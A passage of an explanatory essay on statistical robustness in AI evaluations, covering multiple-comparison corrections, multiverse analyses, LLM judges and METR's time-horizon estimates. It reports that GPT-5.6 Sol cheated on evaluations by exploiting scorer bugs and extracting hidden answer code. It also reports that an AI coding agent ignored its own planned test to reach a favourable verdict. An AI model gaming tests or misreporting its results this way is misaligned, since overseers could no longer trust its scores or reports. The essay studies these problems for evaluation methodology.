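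Rothman's argument is most convincing when the evaluator is looking for harm. If she runs 90 probes for dangerous behaviour after a change in training, missing a problem is usually worse than raising a false alarm, and a strict correction could hide real problems. She can instead treat every result that is significant before correction as a lead and rerun those probes on new items, which is much easier with a language model than with a group of patients. She needs the strict correction when she announces a specific finding without retesting it.

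### Intervals beside corrected p-values

Even researchers who correct their p-values often print uncorrected intervals next to them. In the main setting of Chang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats Qwen3-235B by 7.5 points (interval 2.0 to 13.4) and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.3 points (interval 0.8 to 12.3). Neither comparison survives Holm's procedure, and the researchers claim no significant difference, but both intervals exclude zero, so a reader who looks only at the intervals will find two. Zheng and colleagues label their intervals "pointwise", meaning that each has a 95% chance of containing the true value by itself, with no allowance for the number of intervals.

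The simplest remedy is to widen the intervals using the Bonferroni correction. For six comparisons, each interval has a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/6, or 99.2%, and extends 2.64 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. The first of Chang and colleagues' two intervals then runs from about −0.2 to 15.2, which includes zero and so agrees with the corrected test.

Holm's procedure has no confidence intervals as simple as Bonferroni's, so Holm tests can disagree with the intervals reported beside them. With eight tests, a Bonferroni interval extends 2.73 standard errors each way. For family C in the invented data, it runs from −0.06 to 10.06 and includes zero, although C is significant under Holm with an adjusted p-value of 0.041. The evaluator can report the ordinary intervals if she labels them as uncorrected, or use Bonferroni for both the tests and the intervals and no longer report C as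 significant.

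## Which alternative analyses are fair tests of the same claim

An evaluator can make a sound result look fragile by adding poor analyses to a multiverse. Suppose the average gain of 3.25 points in the invented data comes from accurate verdicts on harmful answers, and the evaluator rescores the answers with a judge that is right only 70% of the time on both harmful and harmless answers. This judge shrinks any real difference between two models to 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 40% of its size, so the expected gain falls to 1.3 points. Adding a dozen such judges would add a dozen weak estimates to the curve, which would show only that the judges were bad. The evaluator can also make a doubtful result look robust by adding near-copies of the specification with the best result.

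### Equivalent, not equivalent or uncertain

Advocates of multiverse analysis usually describe the alternatives as arbitrary or equally reasonable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that researchers have little guidance on how to tell whether they are. They sort analytic decisions into three types:

- **Type E (equivalence):** the researcher has good reasons to think that the options are equally good ways to estimate the same effect.
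- **Type N (nonequivalence):** she has good reasons to think that one option is better, or that the options estimate different effects.
- **Type U (uncertainty):** she can't tell which of these is true.

Type E options belong together in one multiverse. For type U decisions, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend running the alternatives in an openly exploratory way.

Alternative analyses can differ in how well they measure the behaviour and in how precise they are. For example, one may use an accurate judge and another a judge that is right only 70% of the time. Precision depends on sample size, and an analysis of 100 items has twice the standard error of an analysis of 400. If a gain of 4 points has a standard error of 2.0 with 400 items, the same gain would have a standard error of 4.0 with 100 items and would no longer be significant, even if nothing was wrong with the original result.

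Finally, alternative analyses can estimate different effects. Suppose a change in training makes a model safer partly by making its answers shorter. An analyst who adjusts for answer length removes that part of the improvement from her estimate. Her smaller estimate doesn't contradict the unadjusted one, because the unadjusted one measures the total effect.

### Wordings, judges and answer formats

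Rewording an instruction is usually a type E decision if the definition stays the same. Zhang's 12 judge prompts, for example, shared one definition of harm. A multiverse is most useful in cases like this, because nobody has a reason to prefer one wording and the range of results shows real uncertainty. If one prompt had told the judge to count doubtful cases as harmful, it would have set a different threshold, and the decision would have been type N.

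Switching to another judge is usually a type U choice, because the evaluator rarely knows which of the two judges is more accurate. Comparing both judges' labels with human labels can show which one is.

The choice between multiple choice and free text is type N because the two formats measure different abilities. A model can recognise a correct answer that it would never have written, so the evaluator should report the two results separately. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) notes that researchers often treat the extraction of answers from a model's text as a technical detail. It also warns that comparing several prompts finds only the best of a small, arbitrarily chosen set.

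### Three models in every possible order

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, counted how often such choices change which of two models looks better. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on about 295 items from each of five benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are TruthfulQA, BBQ and XSTest. The other two are ToxiGen, which covers implicit hate speech, and CrowS-Pairs, which covers social bias. The researchers varied four choices:

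- the prompt (a minimal instruction, one that gives the model a role, a detailed one, or one that asks for step-by-step reasoning)
- the temperature (0, 0.3 or 0.7)
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (0, 3 or 5)
- the scoring method (reading the answer from free text, or comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers)

The study used probability scoring only at temperature 0, and CrowS-Pairs allows no other scoring method. That leaves 12 configurations for CrowS-Pairs and 48 for each of the other benchmarks, for a total of 612 scores across the three models.

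For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the configurations in which each model was ahead and divided the smaller count by the total. This share is 0% if one model is never ahead and 50% if the two split the configurations evenly. The table gives the largest share among the three pairs, followed by how many of the six possible orderings of the models occurred.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Core choices only | Free text only | Probabilities only |
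|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% (5) | 40.7% (4) | 36.1% (4) | 0% (1) |
| BBQ | 43.8% (4) | 40.7% (3) | 25.0% (3) | 8.3% (2) |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% (5) | 44.4% (4) | 36.1% (5) | 41.7% (3) |
| XSTest | 29.2% (6) | 33.3% (5) | 36.1% (6) | 16.7% (3) |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% (3) | 0% (2) | n/a | 25.0% (3) |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any ordering of the three models by choosing the configuration.

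The core choices leave out the step-by-step prompt and the temperature of 0.7, because neither is a standard default for these benchmarks. Leaving them out removes one ordering on XSTest that occurred only at temperature 0.7. The share of reversals falls on three benchmarks but rises on ToxiGen and XSTest, so the verdicts are not more stable overall.

Keeping one scoring method matters more on TruthfulQA, where all 12 configurations with probability scoring gave the same ordering. The share is so high when both methods are included because the two can favor different models. In the pair with the most reversals, one model led in at least 23 of the 36 free-text configurations, and the other led in at least 10 of the 12 with probability scoring. Much of the apparent instability therefore comes from mixing two different measurements, but not all of it, because reversals also occur within free-text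 scoring on all four benchmarks that allow it.

Poor configurations don't explain the XSTest result either. With the step-by-step prompt, the software could read only 91% of the answers on that benchmark. When the researchers kept only configurations in which the software could read at least 95% of every model's answers, all six orderings still occurred.

### What a reversal does and does not mean

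The share of reversals ignores the size of the gap, so a lead of one item counts as much as a lead of 50. Two equally good models would often swap places after a trivial change, so the share could easily be near 50%. A high share therefore shows that the benchmark doesn't establish a winner, possibly because the models are about equal.

Li and colleagues limit their claims to these three models in compressed (4-bit) form, one set of items per benchmark, and their own software. They didn't test larger or closed models. They chose the configurations by hand and say these are not a representative sample of what evaluators do. The shares are therefore not estimates of how often published rankings are wrong.

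The list of configurations and the measure were fixed before the results were seen, but the pairs to highlight were chosen afterwards. So was a subset of only four configurations per benchmark, used as an extra check. Reversals still occurred in that subset on four of the five benchmarks, but with four configurations, any two-two split gives the maximum of 50%.

In a separate test, they ran one Qwen model with nominally the same settings through three popular evaluation packages. The scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. One package compares the probabilities of complete answers, while another compares those of the letters A to D. An evaluator who switched packages as a robustness check might not realise that she had changed the measurement.

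### Using human ratings to rule out a judge design

Besides the marking task described earlier, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. They combined ten judge models, four rating scales and three levels of prompt detail into 120 judge designs for each task. They then converted all the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared them with human ratings.

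Changing only the rating scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of the variation came from a scale that ran from −3 to 3, on which judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of as moderate toxicity. Among the other scales, changing the scale moved toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points on average.

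Without human ratings, an evaluator would probably have considered all four scales equally reasonable. The ratings show that one is worse, which changes the decision from type U to type N. She can now leave that scale out of her multiverse for a reason unrelated to which model it favours.

More detailed prompts made judges stricter in the marking task but hardly changed their accuracy. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong answers marked as correct, compared with 52.4% with the longest. At the average error rate of 3.5%, switching from the shortest prompt to the longest would lower a model's measured score by about 2 points. The longer prompt adds marking principles and examples, so it is not just a paraphrase, and an evaluator should check which version fits her definition of a correct answer.

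Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the judge model the main source of variation. This is clear for marking and sentiment, but for toxicity the rating scale had a larger average effect (0.19 points, compared with 0.15 for the judge model). How good a judge was also depended on the rest of the design. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 agreed best with the human ratings in four of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, but ranked as low as ninth of ten in two others. An evaluator who validates a judge under one prompt can't assume it will remain a good judge under another.

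### Wrong conclusions from reasonable settings

A small measurement error can change the outcome of a statistical test. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science research with 18 language models and several prompts. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the reference labels gave.

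A researcher who picked one of the settings at random would reach a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses when using the most capable models, and for half when using the smallest. Most errors were missed effects, as expected if noisy labels shrink real differences. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology. It approached 70% for results with p-values near 0.05, where a slight change in the labels can change whether a result is significant.

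The figures for deliberate manipulation are much higher. A researcher who searched through the models and prompts could find a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. She could also hide 98.1% of the true effects and reverse 68.3% of them. These figures reflect the most misleading of many settings, so they rise as more settings are tried.

These figures depend on which settings count as reasonable. Baumann and colleagues exclude only settings that are clearly unreasonable or produce nonsense, and their list includes one-billion-parameter models that few evaluators would choose as judges. A stricter list would probably give a lower risk, although 31% for the best models is still high. The study concerns regressions on labelled texts, so its percentages don't transfer directly to comparisons between AI models. But an evaluator who tests for a difference in a judge's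 verdicts uses machine-made labels in much the same way.

Human labels protected against false positives better than more machine labels did. The false positive rate was about 10% with only 100 human labels and no machine labels, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and machine labels without a statistical correction.

### Robust but wrong about the size

Even fair alternative analyses can agree on a wrong answer. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh applied a specification curve to language models acting as survey respondents. They varied the model, persona, question framing, system instruction, temperature and number of examples, giving 600 specifications for three questions from a 2024 US election survey.

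The expected difference between Democrats and Republicans appeared in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third, well above the threshold of about 49% that the researchers derived by permutation. However, only a comparison with real respondents could show that the simulated difference was too large. On the well-posed questions, it was 1.7 to 2.2 times the real one.

Which choice mattered most depended on the topic. For gun control, question framing explained 16% of the variance and the model 6.5%, while for the other two topics the model mattered most. An evaluator therefore can't learn from one topic which choices are safe to ignore on another. Framing is also hard to classify, because two framings of a question about gun control may be two wordings of the same question or two different questions.

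### Thirteen recomputations of one headline

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) examines a similar problem in research on AI preferences. Hung used five instruments to ask eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations. In one instrument, the model chooses between two outcomes, while in another, collecting points requires more and more until the model stops.

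The headline result is that 87.6% of the variance between models' preferences changes with the instrument used to measure them. In 200 simulated studies with no instrument effect, that share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

Hung recomputed the headline result 13 ways: leaving out each of the five instruments in turn, leaving out each of the five models in the main analysis in turn, removing four outcomes that one instrument couldn't grade properly, and changing the scoring in two ways. The results ranged from 77.7% to 93.4%, so the headline result doesn't depend on any of these choices.

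These checks overlap heavily, and all 13 exclude Claude, Llama and Hermes, which gave too many unusable answers for the main analysis. The checks therefore can't show whether the result holds for those three models. One of the two scoring changes also loses 30% of the data and two instruments, and Hung rightly treats it only as a rough indication.

Two of the five instruments are nearly identical. In one, the model chooses between two outcomes, and in the other, it predicts that choice. Their results correlate at 0.99, and Hung suggests treating them as one instrument. Leaving out only one of them is therefore a weak test, because the other still contributes nearly the same results.

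The instruments also use different tasks. Results from the forced choice hardly correlate with those from the two instruments that increase how much must be given up to avoid an outcome (0.01 and −0.29). If all the instruments are meant to measure the same preference, most of them must measure it badly. If choosing between outcomes and giving something up to avoid one are different behaviours, the disagreement is no more surprising than a difference between multiple-choice and free-text results. Either way, a researcher can't predict one instrument's result from another's, but the 87.6% measures error only if the instruments are meant to measure the same preference.

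### When AI agents choose the analyses

AI agents can now write and run a multiverse of hundreds of analyses in a few hours, but code that runs without an error can still address the wrong question or use an invalid test. The agents' instructions can also influence which analyses they choose.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents based on four language models three data sets, each with a hypothesis to test. One data set came from a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down. The researchers fixed the estimand but let the agents choose the exclusions, control variables and statistical model. They also gave each agent one of five personas. The most sceptical was told to expect the hypothesis to be false, and the most partisan was encouraged to search for specifications that supported it.

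The partisan agents supported the hypothesis more often than the sceptical ones, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the data set. Both personas were extreme, so a slight change of tone would presumably matter less. In the programming data, the partisan agents removed outliers much more often. In the data on red cards in football, the sceptical agents often clustered the standard errors by player, while the partisan ones used less cautious methods. Ignoring repeated observations of a player is hardly an equivalent alternative, for the same reasons that apply to grouped test items.

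The gap of 34 to 66 points remained after screening. An AI auditor read the transcript of every run, checked that the reported numbers came from code the agent had run, and rated 13 aspects of the method, such as whether the analysis matched the estimand. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed this screening and reported all the required results. The exclusion rate was 57% for the most partisan persona and 23% for the neutral one.

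Screening runs one at a time can't remove this kind of bias, because an agent can try ten valid analyses and submit only the most favourable. The auditor may also have been biased. Bertran and colleagues describe it as distinct from the analysts, but they name Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the auditor and one of the four analyst models. Runs by that model had the lowest exclusion rate, 18%, which could reflect better work or the auditor's leniency towards its own style.

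*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that biased instructions had a different effect. A prompt that pushed two coding agents to find support for the hypothesis barely changed their estimates, but it changed one agent's verdict. In one run, the test required by that agent's own plan was not significant, but the agent ignored it and counted results under a looser rule. The specification curve alone would not have shown this, because the bias affected how the agent interpreted the estimates.

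Disagreements can also be hard to trace to one bad choice. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) collected 4,392 specifications that agents ran on one question about immigration and support for welfare. No single choice separated the positive estimates from the negative ones, so an estimate's sign depended on combinations of choices.

### Screening the options before running them

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) screened the options before any agent computed an estimate. They applied their method to ten published studies from a management journal, at $28 to $96 per study. One agent listed possible analytic choices, a second rated each one, a third ran the approved combinations, and a fourth checked the code. The reviews found five errors serious enough to stop the process and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid permutation procedure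 as a randomisation test.

The agents proposed 1,857 options across the ten studies. The second agent rated only about half of them (952) valid. It flagged another 624 as questionable and excluded 281 as invalid. The final grids contained 1,755 estimates.

Most studies kept the direction of their published result across most specifications, but many lost statistical significance. In one study, 95% of the estimates had the published sign, but only 3% both had that sign and were significant. The published analysis clustered standard errors at a finer level than the one at which the treatment was assigned, and the validating agent rated that choice invalid. An AI evaluation has the same problem if it treats questions about one passage as independent.

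The ratings are uncertain. When a model from another developer repeated the whole procedure, its overall verdict matched the first model's on six of the ten studies. In three of the other four, the two models differed on which significance test should count. The screening agent's choice of test in effect decided the result for one study, where no specification supported the published result under the first model's choice, while 38% did under the second's.

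Agents can also miss analysis options. In a pilot on financial data, all 150 agents estimated trends with the same kind of regression, while 58% of human teams had measured relative changes. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the wording of the task may have encouraged the agents' choice. More runs of the same model would have produced more estimates without adding the missing method, so they recommend combining proposals from several models.

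A high share of supportive specifications can still be misleading if they agree because of a common flaw. In another of the ten studies, 91 of 192 valid specifications supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 had the same flaw, since they also showed an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

### Rules for admitting a specification

The usual criteria come from Simonsohn and colleagues, who introduced the specification curve. They say specifications should be "theoretically justified, statistically valid and non-redundant" (quoted in Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Making Uncertainty Visible*). Gao and Xiao based their ratings on these three conditions, and Bertran and colleagues added the requirement that all specifications share the same estimand. Linde and colleagues recommend removing combinations of choices that make no sense and preregistering the rest, because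 choosing which specifications matter gives the researcher another way to influence the result.

These rules exclude some of the specifications in the earlier invented example. Leaving out family A because of its very large gain is a choice that depends on the result. Leaving out family H for its ambiguous items is fair only if the evaluator applied the same standard to all eight families without knowing which model had done better. Leaving out a family also changes the estimand if the headline is about the average over these eight families, but not if they are a sample from a wider range of behaviours.

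A researcher who commits to one analysis needs the rules mainly to choose it well. Redundant alternatives can't affect her headline result, because it comes from a single planned test. She can also run the uncertain alternatives if she labels them exploratory.

The rules for choosing analyses matter more to supporters of multiverse analysis, because the list of specifications determines the result. A joint permutation test keeps the false positive rate at the intended level even if the list contains near-copies or poor measurements, as long as the evaluator fixed the list in advance. But poor measurements can hide a real effect, and near-copies can give one analysis most of the influence on the median.

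An evaluator who builds analytic choices into the error bar can treat only type E options as draws from a common pool. A bad judge would pull the average towards zero, and averaging options with different estimands would give a number with no clear meaning. Near-copies are especially harmful because they make the error bar too small. Suppose two wordings of a judge prompt give gains of 2 and 6 points. The average is 4 points, and the standard error from the choice of wording is 2.0. If the evaluator adds eight near-copies of the second wording, all with a gain of 6, the average rises to 5.6 and the calculated standard error falls to 0.4, although she has learned nothing more about how much the wording matters.

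## METR's time horizons under alternative analyses

METR's time horizon, one of the most widely cited headline results in AI evaluation, estimates how long a task an AI model can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours. The model usually works much faster than a person, so the estimate doesn't mean it can work alone for 12 hours.

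METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates. Readers use the plot to judge how capable the newest model is and how fast horizons are growing.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR's early 2026 suite has 228 tasks in 79 families (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The tasks take people between one second and 30 hours, and most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR usually times several professionals on a task and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it has no valid times and uses an expert's estimate.

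Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The probability of success is 50% when t equals h and 80% when t equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Opus 4.6, β is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, or a little over an hour. Thomas Kwa of METR warns that the two horizons aren't independent estimates, because both are calculated from the same two parameters. A model that improves on hard tasks can get a flatter curve and therefore a lower 80% horizon.

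Large task families would dominate the fit if every task counted equally, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family of one task. This is a compromise between weighting tasks equally and weighting families equally. Removing the weighting changes the horizons by less than 10%.

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap over task families, tasks and attempts. Resampling only the attempts would give a much narrower interval, because a model tends to pass or fail the same task consistently. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures if attempts were independent given a task's length, but the actual share is 83%.

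Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few failures to show the limit of its ability.

### A mistake and several alternatives

In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its software, METR published a review by the statistician Alexander Barry of how much the horizons depend on the analysis. The software had included a penalty on β², a standard technique called regularization, which pulled every slope towards zero and made the curves too flat. For a strong model, most of the data are successes on tasks shorter than its horizon. A flatter curve that still fits those successes reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty raised the estimate. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons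 by up to 20%.

Even without the penalty, failures on very easy tasks can make the curve too flat. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on a one-minute task, so a single failure there counts heavily against that curve. Barry showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

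He then tried about ten other curves, including ones that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and ones that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most gave a lower 50% horizon than METR's curve and a higher 80% horizon. Other choices mattered about as much:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
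| METR's logistic curve | 11 h 59 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10 h 30 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

(The second and third values are calculated from published percentage changes.)

The analysis of private tasks leaves out the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, in case a model has seen them in training. This changes the horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from excluding RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on four of them in 86% to 100% of attempts, while its predecessor succeeded in at most 50%.

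Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. If the model hadn't seen the solutions, the private-only analysis discards sound evidence and changes the estimand by removing one kind of task altogether. If it had seen them, the lower, private-only figure would be the better one. The two analyses therefore aren't equivalent specifications.

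### Noise in the task lengths

METR fits its curve as if each task's length were known, but people differ widely in how long they take. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks recorded as longest, for the same reason that the largest of several noisy gains is usually too large. When METR (2026) introduced the suite in January, it had successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

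To estimate the effect, Barry used a method called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate":

1. Add random noise to the task lengths and refit the curve, 200 times for each of several amounts of noise.
2. Measure how the horizon changes, on average, as the noise increases.
3. Extend that trend backwards to the point where there would be no noise.

For Opus 4.6, the fitted trend implies that doubling the variance of the noise multiplies the horizon by about 1.56. Removing the existing noise should then divide it by 1.56, which gives the 7 hours 38 minutes in the table. But in individual simulations with roughly double the noise, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%, and the data can't confirm that the trend holds below the existing noise level. Overall, Barry estimates that removing the noise would reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, though he can't rule out anything from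 0% to 60%.

### Why one slope predicted best

To compare the curves, Barry tested how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. For every combination of model and task family, he removed that model's attempts on that family, fitted the curve to the remaining data and scored its predictions of the missing results. He left out whole families rather than single tasks because a model's results on similar tasks in the same family would have made the missing results too easy to predict.

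The best predictions came from a logistic curve with a separate horizon for each model but the same slope for all. Separate slopes can fit real differences between models, but each is estimated from a single model's results, so it also fits chance failures, and here the extra noise outweighed the benefit. Barry found that predictions kept improving the more strongly he pulled the slopes towards their average, and a common slope is the limit of doing this. The original penalty pulled the slopes towards zero, although there was no reason to expect them to be near zero.

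Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result with data on 26 models, where the common slope predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures. For Opus 4.6, the common slope lowers the estimated horizon by about 30% and makes it much less sensitive to noise in the task lengths. After the SIMEX adjustment for this noise, the estimate is 7 hours 51 minutes with the common slope and 7 hours 38 minutes with separate slopes. Prediction across the whole suite is a better reason to choose a curve than habit, though it doesn't directly test the horizon of one very strong model.

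### What it means to stay inside the interval

Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside METR's confidence intervals, and that the selection of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. Every value in the table does fall within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours. But that interval shows how much the estimate might change if METR drew different tasks, while the alternative analyses use the same tasks, so an alternative can differ consistently from the original and still fall inside it. For example, if an alternative gave a horizon 30% lower in every bootstrap draw, its interval would run from 3.5 to 46 hours, almost entirely inside the original.

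A paired comparison would be more informative. METR could fit both curves to each redrawn set of tasks and report an interval for the ratio of the two horizons.

In January, METR moved from Vivaria, its in-house system for running evaluations, to Inspect, a public one. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, well inside the earlier interval of 4.2 to 18.1 minutes. But when METR compared each model's scores task by task, GPT-4o did significantly worse under Inspect, as did one of the other four models. METR also tested each task separately for a difference between the two systems and found three significant ones. About four could be expected by chance among the 82 tasks that had shown some difference, so these three are no reason to suspect particular tasks.

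Nearly all the alternative analyses give an estimate below 12 hours. They aren't independent evidence, since they share their data and several correct the same overly flat curve. Still, Barry gives reasons to expect an upward bias, from both the flat curve and overestimated lengths for long tasks. An estimate of about 8 hours would represent these analyses better than 12, but its interval would still be very wide.

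The choice matters even more for comparisons between models. Lee notes that Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Most models' horizons change by no more than 10% on private tasks. If the same is true of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 is ahead by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. The apparent doubling therefore depends largely on a handful of public tasks.

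### A stretch where task length says little

All these curves except the ones without a fixed shape assume a smooth decline in success with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve, f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI and is the same for every model:

log odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is a model's ability and β is the common slope. The second version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and related tasks have similar difficulty. Both versions predicted held-out families better than the common-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. The measures overlap, so these are not 12 separate confirmations. For most individual models, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance.

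The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly more difficult for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same size on METR's plot.

For six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincide. Barry had also tried flexible curves, but fitted one to each model separately, which probably explains why those curves predicted less well.

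Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, α, without converting them into time. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's plot may therefore represent general ability on these tasks well, even where its units of human time are misleading.

### Three ways to count cheating

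The choice of how to treat cheating had much larger consequences for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

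| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon in hours (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 (5 to 40) |
| Discard | 71 (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | over 270 |

Here, an alternative analysis gives an estimate outside the interval. The three figures measure different quantities, so the evaluator has to choose the estimand before judging which estimate is best.

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, so the time horizon reflects how long a task the model can complete by permitted means. Sticking to this rule protects against choosing one to suit the result. But it can understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating.

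If cheating counts as success, the results measure whether the model can get past the scorer by any means. The time a human needs for the task then means little, because a bug in the scorer isn't necessarily harder to exploit in a 20-hour task than in a 2-hour one.

Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated would be fair only if cheating were unrelated to difficulty. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts tend to be the ones that were going well, and the estimate is too high. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data on several long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

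The model's standing against others also depends on this choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, a later Anthropic model, while the other two figures would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead. METR called none of the three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

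### The level and the trend

Kwa argues that the growth rate matters more than any single model's horizon. On METR's logarithmic plot, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. For instance, averaging people's times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the average by about 25% but wouldn't affect how fast horizons double.

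Choices that mainly affect recent models change the slope, but not by much. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 came out 35 months later. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, horizons doubled on average every 4.7 months between the two. If its horizon is instead 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest value in the table above, that is less than half as long, but growth is still rapid, with a doubling every 5.5 months.

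The starting year makes a bigger difference. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it reported these doubling times:

| Models released since | Original suite | Expanded suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first row uses the original estimates for models before 2023 in both columns.)

A doubling time of 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, while 89 days means 17-fold growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the update, reports growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Changing the tasks also lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The new doubling time since 2023 is inside the old interval, but METR points out that this is weak reassurance, since the interval allows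 for an entirely new set of tasks and the two suites share most of theirs.

There may be a good reason to start in 2024, such as a change in how developers train models. But an analyst who picks the starting year after looking at the plot should account for having chosen among several years. They could simulate growth at a constant rate with realistic noise, find the starting year that gives the fastest growth in each simulation, and count how often that growth is at least as fast as the observed growth since 2024. METR gives no interval for the doubling times since 2024.

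### Critics and replies

Critics have pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models were improving in 2025. One or two extra successes on these tasks could noticeably raise a model's time horizon. Expanding the suite lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

Critics also object that the logistic curve produces the exponential trend by assumption. They showed that a model's overall accuracy, a fixed slope and the lengths of the tasks are enough to reproduce the trend. This suggests that the horizon adds little to plain accuracy, but it also means that the trend hardly depends on the details of the curve. METR staff reply that many other curves lead to the same trend. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) provides some support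 for the approach from mathematical problems. Its curve had a different shape, but it ranked the models in much the same way as METR's and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian, whose curves changed several horizons, don't dispute the exponential growth.

Extending the trend into the future is harder to defend. A steady exponential, two accelerating curves and one that levels off all fit the data since 2023 about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. Adding older results, back to GPT-2 in 2019, left the four just as hard to tell apart, although Kwa had expected those results to favour some of them.

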